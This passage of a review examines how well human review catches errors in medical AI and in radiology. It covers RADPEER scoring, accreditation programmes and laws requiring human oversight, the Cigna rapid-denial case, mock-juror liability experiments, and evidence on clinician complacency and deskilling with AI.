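Many facilities met the requirement with RADPEER, a scoring system that the ACR designed to take little extra time. A radiologist who reads a new scan usually compares it with the patient's previous one. RADPEER treats this comparison as a review, so the radiologist only has to add a score for the earlier report (Borgstede and Wilcox, 2007, *Quality care and safety know no borders*). The ACR collects the scores and lets radiologists compare their results confidentially with their peers'.

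O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, used a version with five scores. A 0 gives praise and a 1 means agreement. Scores of 2 to 4 mean that the first radiologist missed or misjudged something. A 2 is for a diagnosis that radiologists would not usually make, a 3 is for one they should usually make, and a 4 is for one they should almost always make. The reviewer sees both the old report and the new scan. Reading the old report may make the reviewer more likely to agree with it, but the new scan can reveal a mistake, such as a missed small tumour that has since grown.

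In six earlier studies that O'Keeffe and colleagues tabulated, reviewers disagreed with 2.9% to 4.4% of reports. In their own pilot, ten radiologists in Edmonton, Canada, reviewed 1,705 cases and disagreed with 0.7%. They gave a score of 3 or 4 to ten reports, or about one in 170. But when radiologists in a study read the same scans without seeing one another's reports, disagreement can reach 30% or more.

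Part of the gap arises because most disagreements are about missed abnormalities, and research collections contain far more abnormal scans than a clinic sees. The gap therefore does not mean that RADPEER reviewers overlooked nine errors in ten. If half of the research scans were abnormal, compared with a tenth in the clinic, a 30% disagreement rate in the research would fall to 6% in the clinic for that reason alone. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites studies with a more typical mix of cases, in which radiologists disagreed on only 1% to 3%. RADPEER's overall rates are therefore not obviously too low.

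Some of the detailed results are harder to believe, such as the Edmonton reviewers scoring 385 mammograms and disagreeing with none of the reports. In Cooper and colleagues' English data, second readers who could see the first opinion disagreed with it in about 3.4% of cases. At that rate, the Edmonton reviewers would have disagreed with about 13 reports. The comparison is rough because a RADPEER reviewer judges whether a colleague made an error, while a second reader judges whether to recall the woman. The RADPEER reviewer also often knows that the woman has stayed healthy.

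### Why critics thought it measured compliance

Better evidence that RADPEER missed errors comes from how radiologists used it. One research team read reviewers' comments alongside scores of 1 and found criticisms that should have earned a 2. Some critics thought radiologists were reluctant to criticise colleagues. Radiologists also tended to skip reviews when they were busy, and O'Keeffe and colleagues think they probably skipped the most complex cases, which are the most likely to contain errors.

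The Edmonton pilot tried to prevent this by using software to choose cases at random and present them during normal work. One of the three researchers worked for the company that made the software. The ten reviewers had volunteered, but they left 24% of their assigned reviews undone, and one completed only 26%. Reluctance was not the only reason, since some of the old images or reports were unavailable. At another hospital, completion rose from 42% to 76% over a year in which each radiologist received a monthly compliance report.

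A report on completed reviews gives radiologists a reason to complete them, and the quickest way is to enter a score of 1. A facility could then satisfy its accreditor with a full set of 1s, whether its radiologists had made no errors or its reviewers had hardly looked. Scores for serious disagreements were also unreliable. When several specialists rescored 25 of these disagreements, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.11 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so whether a radiologist got a 3 or a 1 could depend largely on who did the review.

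After the pilot, the Edmonton practice made participation compulsory for all its clinic radiologists. Comparing the two phases could have shown whether compulsory reviewers find more errors than volunteers, but the paper includes results only from the voluntary phase.

### Peer learning

Radiologists developed *peer learning* because they were dissatisfied with scoring. When a radiologist comes across an instructive case during ordinary work, such as a missed fracture or a colleague's unusually good catch, they submit it to a coordinator, who removes the names. The group then discusses the case at a regular meeting. Nobody scores it or uses it in decisions about anyone's job.

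The ACR now accepts peer learning as another way to meet its accreditation requirement. A facility needs a written policy and a minimum level of participation, and each year it must record how many cases radiologists submitted and what improvements followed. Although the programme is compulsory, the checking within it is voluntary, because radiologists submit the cases they think are worth discussing.

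Cases chosen this way should contain many more errors than a random sample, and people may be more willing to submit a colleague's mistake if it won't count against the colleague. But the facility can no longer estimate how often its radiologists are wrong, because it cannot tell how many errors nobody noticed. This would be a larger loss with AI than with people, since a hospital needs to know whether a program's error rate has changed after a software update. The hospital could estimate that rate from a small random sample of blinded re-reads and use peer learning to address the causes of the errors.

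### What accreditors require for AI

American accreditors' AI programmes mostly concern how an organisation manages its tools. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the country's largest hospital accreditor, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to put somebody with technical expertise in charge of AI, ask vendors how they tested their products, look for bias, train staff and keep testing each tool after introducing it. It does not tell hospitals to have a person check each output, or to measure how many of the AI's errors their staff catch.

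The amount of testing depends on risk. Hospitals should check tools more often if they inform clinical decisions, and can check tools for administration or documentation "periodically". AI scribes seem to belong in the second group, although some of the drafts at UC Davis contained errors that could have caused serious harm. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also encourage confidential reporting of safety incidents involving AI, but as with medication errors, staff can report only the incidents they notice.

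The guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification that the Joint Commission launched in June 2026. The certification standards cover governance, data management, bias, monitoring, and transparency and training (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). The Joint Commission certifies the organisation and does not assess individual AI products. CHAI has published playbooks to help hospitals qualify. The eight topics listed in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* don't include human review of individual outputs. In August, Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). The National Law Review expects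 the guidance to influence later accreditation standards, which hospitals would find much harder to ignore.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) began with a recognition scheme called ARCH-AI in June 2024. AuntMinnie's *ACR launches AI quality assurance program for radiology facilities* reports that the scheme's criteria include an AI governance group with members from several disciplines and an inventory of the algorithms in use. Facilities attest to their own compliance, according to the ACR's *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI*.

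On December 2, 2026, the ACR announced a formal accreditation programme that will evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported earlier that the ACR would need enough qualified peer reviewers for the programme, so outside reviewers will probably check what facilities now attest for themselves. The ACR expected to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation was in place.

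The ACR also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor how well their AI performs (American College of Radiology, 2026). If practices judge an AI by how often it agrees with the radiologist's report, they will be unable to see errors that the AI and the radiologist share, as happened at Northwell.

Laboratories have a separate accreditor, the College of American Pathologists (CAP). US law requires laboratories to meet federal standards but lets them choose among approved accreditors, so CAP's requirements bind only laboratories that choose it. These laboratories must validate a test method, including any software it relies on, before using it for patients. CAP also has a 2019 guideline for image analysis software that measures HER2, a protein that helps doctors choose a breast cancer treatment. It recommends that the pathologist who completes the report look at the area the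 software analysed and verify the result in every case. This is a clinical recommendation, not a general accreditation rule for AI.

| Programme | Compulsory? | Main subject | Human check of every output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | No | Governance, data, bias, monitoring, training | Not one of its five areas |
| ACR recognition (ARCH-AI) | No | Governance, inventory of algorithms | Not among the published criteria above |
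| ACR accreditation | Pilot only, from 2027 | Governance, deployment, monitoring | Not part of the announced scope |
| CAP accreditation | For laboratories that choose CAP | Validation of test methods | Recommended for HER2 software in a separate guideline |

Without such a rule, radiologists still interpret scans and sign their reports, and doctors still sign their notes, because of older rules and professional duties. The accreditors have left that sign-off unchanged and added supervision of the software. But a hospital with an excellent governance committee might still not know whether the people signing catch 30% or 90% of the AI's errors.

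### Laws that require human review

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the article mentions by name), interpret the output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

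These provisions require that someone be able to intervene, but not that someone examine every result. A hospital could comply with Article 14 and still let an AI clear some mammograms without a radiologist's review, unless another rule, such as the German screening guideline, prevents it.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. The rule protects people whom the system wrongly identifies, but it doesn't help find matches the system misses, because people verify only the matches it reports. American cytology law similarly requires a second check of every abnormal smear but allows laboratories to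 recheck as few as 10% of the negative ones.

How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. If two people compare the same pair of photographs after the system has declared a match, both start from the same suggestion and may make the same mistake, even if neither knows what the other decided. Similarly, Skitka's pairs of students followed about as many wrong instructions as individuals did.

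The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as biometric identification and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It will therefore be some time before anyone can measure how Article 14 affects error detection.

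Several American states already have narrower laws. Since September 2025, a Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, has allowed health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all the records it creates, following standards from the state medical board. They must also tell patients they use AI. The law does not specify how long the review should take or what the practitioner should compare each record with.

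California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to include a disclaimer in any message about a patient's care that generative AI has written, and to explain how to reach a person. A clinic can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This encourages review without requiring it, but the exemption protects patients only if reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, primary-care doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Patients who received those messages would not be warned that AI had written them.

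Other state laws restrict how insurers use AI to refuse payment for care, and require more from the reviewer than a signature. California's Senate Bill 1120, also in force since January 2025, allows only a qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

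### Denials signed in seconds

A case at Cigna, a large American health insurer, shows why legislators might want that detail. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 news article by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a program called PxDx. The program checked the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the program sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Many states' rules expected a doctor to examine such a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds.

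According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. The same doctors could not have done that in two months, however conscientious they were. Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors, send them fewer claims or admit that a computer was making the decisions.

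Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was a simple way to speed up payment for common, fairly inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review did not deny anyone care because it came after treatment. PxDx matched codes and was much simpler than current AI. The reporting also does not show how many denials were wrong, so the catch rate cannot be calculated. But a doctor who never opens a file can notice almost nothing about the patient that the program missed, so d must have been close to zero for such errors.

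A congressional committee asked Cigna for information about the program in May 2023, and patients in California sued in July. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. California passed Senate Bill 1120 in 2024. Under a law like that, a batch of 50 signatures would be evidence of a violation, though it might have counted as compliance with a rule that required only a doctor's approval.

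### Whether rules can make people good reviewers

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks most rules of this kind expect oversight that people generally can't provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, mainly on how public bodies use algorithms to make decisions. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Drawing on earlier experiments, Green argued that people defer to bad advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling the two apart.

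He also argued that such policies can do harm. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of those who chose the algorithm. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

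The reader experiments support much of Green's first claim, since clinicians in them often missed more than half of the AI's errors. But if the AI is going to be used anyway, a reviewer who catches 39% of the cancers it misses still helps those patients. Green's second claim is the stronger objection to a weak review rule, because a hospital that expects its reviewers to catch nearly everything may accept a worse program than it otherwise would.

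Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share many of these doubts in *Humans in the Loop* but conclude that lawmakers should write better rules. They argue that a rule should state the person's role and regulate the person and the machine as one system. A reviewer who must catch errors needs different conditions from one who must explain a decision to the patient or take responsibility for it.

Some medical rules already set such conditions. US cytology law limits how many slides a screener can examine in a day, so a laboratory cannot comply if it works at Cigna's speed. English breast screening sets a minimum caseload for readers, sends disagreements to arbitration and audits missed cancers. Rules can therefore specify time, authority and audit. Newer AI laws do this only in part. The AI Act calls for authority and training, and Arizona's law calls for independent judgement, but neither sets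 a minimum time or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

It is uncertain whether such conditions would raise detection enough to answer Green. English readers work under all of them, but no programme has tested their effect by randomly removing them. The Sydney nurses had a detailed policy on independent checks and almost never followed it, so writing a condition down is not enough. A requirement to measure the catch rate, for instance with planted errors, would come closest to meeting Green's demand for evidence, and it would also show when people were following a rule only on paper.

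In *The practice of radiology needs to change*, Giles Maskell, a former president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, argues for more compulsory review to catch radiologists' errors, not AI's. He puts the everyday error rate at 3% to 5%, and at 20% to 30% for complex scans such as CT and MRI. He estimates that at least a million of the roughly 40 million radiology reports issued in England each year contain an error. Most of these errors do no harm. He wants the profession to define certain "high stakes" examinations that must have a second, independent reading, such as scans of patients whose doctors strongly suspect a new or returning cancer.

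Maskell's proposal would avoid some of the problems of reviewing everything. Disease would be more common in the scans that second readers see, so they should miss less of it if Evans and colleagues are right about the effect of rarity. They would also have fewer scans to read, which matters because Maskell blames a shortage of radiologists for the lack of second readings so far. It is less certain that the selected scans would include the errors. In cervical screening, rescreening smears from women at higher risk found little. A patient whose cancer nobody suspects depends most on the first reader but would not qualify for a second.

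For AI, the same approach would require an independent human reading wherever a miss would be most harmful. That is a sensible way to ration radiologists' time, as long as patients qualify based on their symptoms or history rather than the AI's own score.

### What jurors blame radiologists for

A doctor may check AI output carefully for fear of a lawsuit, even where no law or accreditor requires it. Court trials of radiologists who used AI are still too rare to study, so researchers at Brown University and their colleagues have run experiments with mock jurors. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the first experiment, published in May 2025. More than 1,300 people each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied the story's details about AI, and the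 participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

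Jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that the AI had found. When the AI had missed it too, jurors judged them about as leniently as when there was no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes the study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, who suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn how often it is wrong.

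These results suggest that lawsuits push radiologists to take an AI's alarms seriously but give them little extra reason to search for what it has missed. An accurate AI may even weaken that reason. When jurors learned that only 1% of the AI's normal results were wrong, the share siding with the brain-bleed patient fell from 50% to 34%. A radiologist who misses an abnormality is therefore legally safer if the AI missed it too, though the mistake is just as bad for the patient. This fits Bernstein and colleagues' earlier experiment with chest X-rays, in which radiologists followed the AI slightly more often when its answer stayed on file.

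In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists (32%) said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Only four said they looked less thoroughly after the AI had labelled a scan normal, but people are poor judges of their own thoroughness, as the students who followed a robot showed.

The same group then tested whether the way a radiologist uses the AI affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which was published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent brain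 damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the AI's result. The abstract *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient in the single-reading version, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the two-reading version (p = 0.0002). The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

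Reading first without the AI therefore removed most or all of the extra blame for disagreeing with it. Jurors may have valued the independent opinion, or they may have thought that two looks showed more care than one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no juror read about a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's result visible both times.

A hospital's lawyers would have a reason to favour a blinded first reading, which regulators and accreditors have mostly not required. In an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the legal risk.

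The legal benefit does not depend on catching more errors. The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, and the patient suffered the same injury. In Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment, judging first barely reduced how often radiologists adopted the AI's altered grade. If a hospital adopted two readings to protect itself, the second could become a formality, because a record of it would be useful in court whether or not the radiologist looked carefully.

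Unlike a real jury, the mock jurors also answered alone and online after reading a short description, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI has missed the abnormality too. There is therefore no evidence yet that radiologists face less liability for doing the kind of independent search that could find cancers the AI missed.

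Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* that people held a hospital more responsible for harm to a patient, and said they would be more likely to complain or sue, when AI had been involved than when a doctor had acted alone. The reaction was milder if the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. This gives hospitals a reason to keep a doctor visibly involved, but people in such a study judge the doctor's involvement from a description and cannot know how many errors the doctor would have caught.

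## What happens when required review becomes routine

Most experiments on AI errors lasted a few hours, and most hospitals that have published figures gave one average for the whole period. A hospital that requires doctors to review AI output will want them to do so for years. In that time they may become careless, but they may also learn where the AI tends to go wrong, and either could make them correct it less often.

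### Four ways a check can weaken

"Complacency" covers several problems. Staff may skip the check. They may do it but start from the AI's answer instead of forming their own. They may form their own view but look less carefully than they used to. Or they may look as carefully as ever but have lost the skill to see the error.

| Problem | What falls | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped checks | Coverage | Observation, or computer logs of what the reviewer opened |
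| Lost independence | Detection of the AI's own errors | Compare misses on the AI's errors with misses on planted ones |
| Less attention | Detection in ordinary work | Errors planted in ordinary work |
| Lost skill | Detection even in a test | Regular tests without AI |

Coverage is the easiest measure to record, but it can be high even when the check fails in another way. The Sydney nurses double-checked 93.5% of the doses that needed it, but only 1% independently.

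*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a measure of a checker's independence in software testing that could also work in medicine. It divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own mistakes by their miss rate on mistakes planted separately. A doctor who misses 60% of an AI's errors but only 30% of planted ones has a ratio of 2, while a fully independent checker would have a ratio of 1. A high ratio doesn't prove that the doctor is copying the AI, since some cases are hard for both. But if the ratio rises over the years while the software stays the same, growing deference to the AI is the more likely explanation.

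Distinguishing inattention from lost skill requires a test. Radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed planted cancers less than half as often in a test session as in the clinic, so a lack of skill did not cause most of the clinic misses.

### Compulsory checklists in Ontario

All surgical teams in Ontario, Canada, adopted a surgical safety checklist between 2008 and 2010. The World Health Organization (WHO) had developed a 19-item checklist for teams to use at three points during an operation, to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the procedure and whether the patient has had antibiotics. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals that tried it, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

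*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance. No hospital had a significant fall in deaths. Yet after June 2010, hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

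Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety who wrote an editorial on the study, thinks Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist badly. He told PSNet, in *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), that its real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training and support that the hospitals did not get. He contrasted Ontario with a project in Michigan to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. Hospitals there volunteered, their chief executives had to commit in writing, and staff trained for five months beforehand. According to figures quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the mean infection rate in Michigan fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of use. The lower rate was measured 16 to 18 months after the start, so the effect had not worn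 off by then.

Urbach's team answered its critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). They pointed out that few people had considered that the checklist itself might do little. The early studies implied that it prevented about half of deaths after surgery, but earlier research suggested that even perfect care could not prevent that many. Those studies also compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a control group. Such comparisons make a checklist look more effective than it is if they count only the operations in which the surgical team completed it, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies.

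After a Dutch hospital made the surgical checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. The odds of death were 77% lower than before for those patients, but 57% higher for patients whose teams did not use the checklist at all. Skipping a checklist that nobody had used the year before can't have made surgery so much more dangerous, so the patients must have differed. Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the gap. Studies of AI review will have the same problem if they compare cases that doctors checked with cases they skipped.

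Another critic, the surgeon Atul Gawande, objected that the Ontario study covered too few operations, that they were not complex enough, and that three months was too short, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*. He is partly right, because the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, which rules out the halving seen in the WHO study but not a useful benefit. A 20% fall would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in those three months. Ontario also had less room to improve, since its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the WHO hospitals' rate after it, and 61% of the patients went home the same day.

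Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit. Another review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, describes a Scottish study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, while other patients' death rates did not improve similarly. Surgical deaths kept falling after the checklist was in place, but more slowly than during its introduction. The checklist was one part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may explain some of the decline.

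The early studies probably overestimated the checklist's effect, and many Ontario teams may also have used it superficially. The compliance figures don't show how much each contributed, because the hospitals reported their own compliance, often relying on a nurse in the operating room to record whether the team had completed the checklist. But two findings weigh against Leape's account. All but four of the hospitals had run an educational programme or something similar, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, did no better than late adopters. This comparison of early and late adopters is the closest the study comes to comparing voluntary with required adoption. The study can't show whether the checklist lost its effect over the years, since the second period ended six months after adoption.

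### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

An earlier generation of breast-screening software entered routine use before anyone knew how well radiologists would work with it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. Radiologists soon used it for most American screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

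*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists had read with detection software and 129,807 they had read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. According to The ASCO Post, sensitivity and specificity did not differ between the two groups. The software group had a higher detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ, but not for invasive cancer or for cancer overall.

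The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports that radiologists who worked both at sites with the software and at sites without it had lower sensitivity when they used it. Because these were the same radiologists, the difference can't be explained by weaker ones choosing the software, though the sites may have had different patients. The result fits an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which readers with such software recognised fewer of the cancers it had missed than readers without it. Lehman told AuntMinnie, in *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, that the technology was "a story of getting ahead of ourselves".

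This history is a warning about early optimism more than evidence of decline. The published averages don't show whether radiologists caught fewer of the software's misses in 2009 than in 2003. Current AI is also far more accurate than that software, so its errors could be rarer and people could trust it more. No rule changed either. Payment encouraged centres to buy the software, but a radiologist had to read the mammogram with or without it.

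### How reliance changes with experience

The best record of one AI over several years comes from the American hospital system where radiologists use software to look for lung clots. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists there rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They suggest that the radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or may have started deferring to the AI.

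The fall in the rejection rate from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second could mean that radiologists became better at judging alerts or that they accepted more false ones. If 12% of the alerts were false, radiologists wrongly dismissed at least 180 real clots per 1,000 alerts in the first year and may have judged every alert correctly by the second. If 30% were false, they could have judged every alert correctly in the first year, but accepted at least 180 false alarms per 1,000 alerts by the second. The software's interface also improved during the study, and the software reached eight sites at different times, so the radiologists' habits may not explain the whole change.

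The results for scans that the AI called clear are more reassuring. Radiologists found a clot in 2% to 3% of these scans throughout. If they had gradually stopped searching them, that figure should have fallen, provided that the AI kept missing about as many clots. However, the reported range is also consistent with a drop from 3% to 2%, which would mean that radiologists were finding a third fewer clots.

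Other studies measured speed or opinions instead of errors. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board* followed 37 doctors who used an AI to help choose cancer treatments. The share who needed no more than 30 minutes to settle on a diagnosis and treatment plan rose from 40% after three months to 67.7% after six. The researchers attribute this to experience, but doctors who had stopped questioning the AI would have become faster too. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a small study of doctors who edited AI-written answers to patients, one participant worried that the answers "can manipulate our thinking". The researchers saw a risk that doctors would adopt the AI's phrasing and judgement over time, but they did not follow anyone for months.

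Attention to an AI may also fade within a single day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| Doctor's procedures that day | With AI | Without AI |
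|---|---|---|
| First to third | 49.9% | 39.4% |
| Fourth to seventh | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The AI's benefit had disappeared by the fourth procedure. Ordinary tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because doctors without AI did as well later in the day as earlier, just as screening readers in England found cancers equally well throughout a batch. The researchers suspect that the doctors using AI got tired of its alerts.

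Experience can also make people respond better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw its alerts. When the AI found a serious problem, it showed a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then ignore. It also analysed the other clinicians' visits without showing them anything.

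In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts and had to acknowledge them resolved only slightly more of the problems than clinicians who did not see them, although Penda judged the alerts to be good. Penda then sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among colleagues, and coached them individually. The rate dropped substantially. Clinicians in the AI group also began making fewer errors before any alert appeared, which suggests that they were learning from the AI. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In this study the AI checked people, but people who check an AI could get the same kind of feedback.

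### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who rely on an AI might eventually become worse at the task, and then they could not check the AI's work properly however hard they tried. This debate started with evidence from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

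*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not change the result.

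A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes, and the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how much they find. Zhou also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment.

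The results on AI days add to the doubt. In the same three months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection, something about the patients or the workload may have lowered it on days both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that unaided detection had really fallen, and that randomised trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. The centres with the highest initial rates had the biggest drops, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

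*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that was better designed to detect lasting harm. Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
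|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The inexperienced doctors may have improved, but they also had many more months of training by then.

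Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may be temporary. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI could lower detection on days without it and then disappear once the AI is gone for good, in which case the doctors would have lost attention rather than skill. The two studies also counted different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the drop in detection seems to have been in smaller or less dangerous growths, and the Norwegian measure would not show a drop confined to very small polyps.

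*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal and finds no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster than before. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. The evidence for lasting skill loss is weak, but none of these studies covers doctors who trained with AI from the start and never learned to work without it.

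### Telling calibration from neglect

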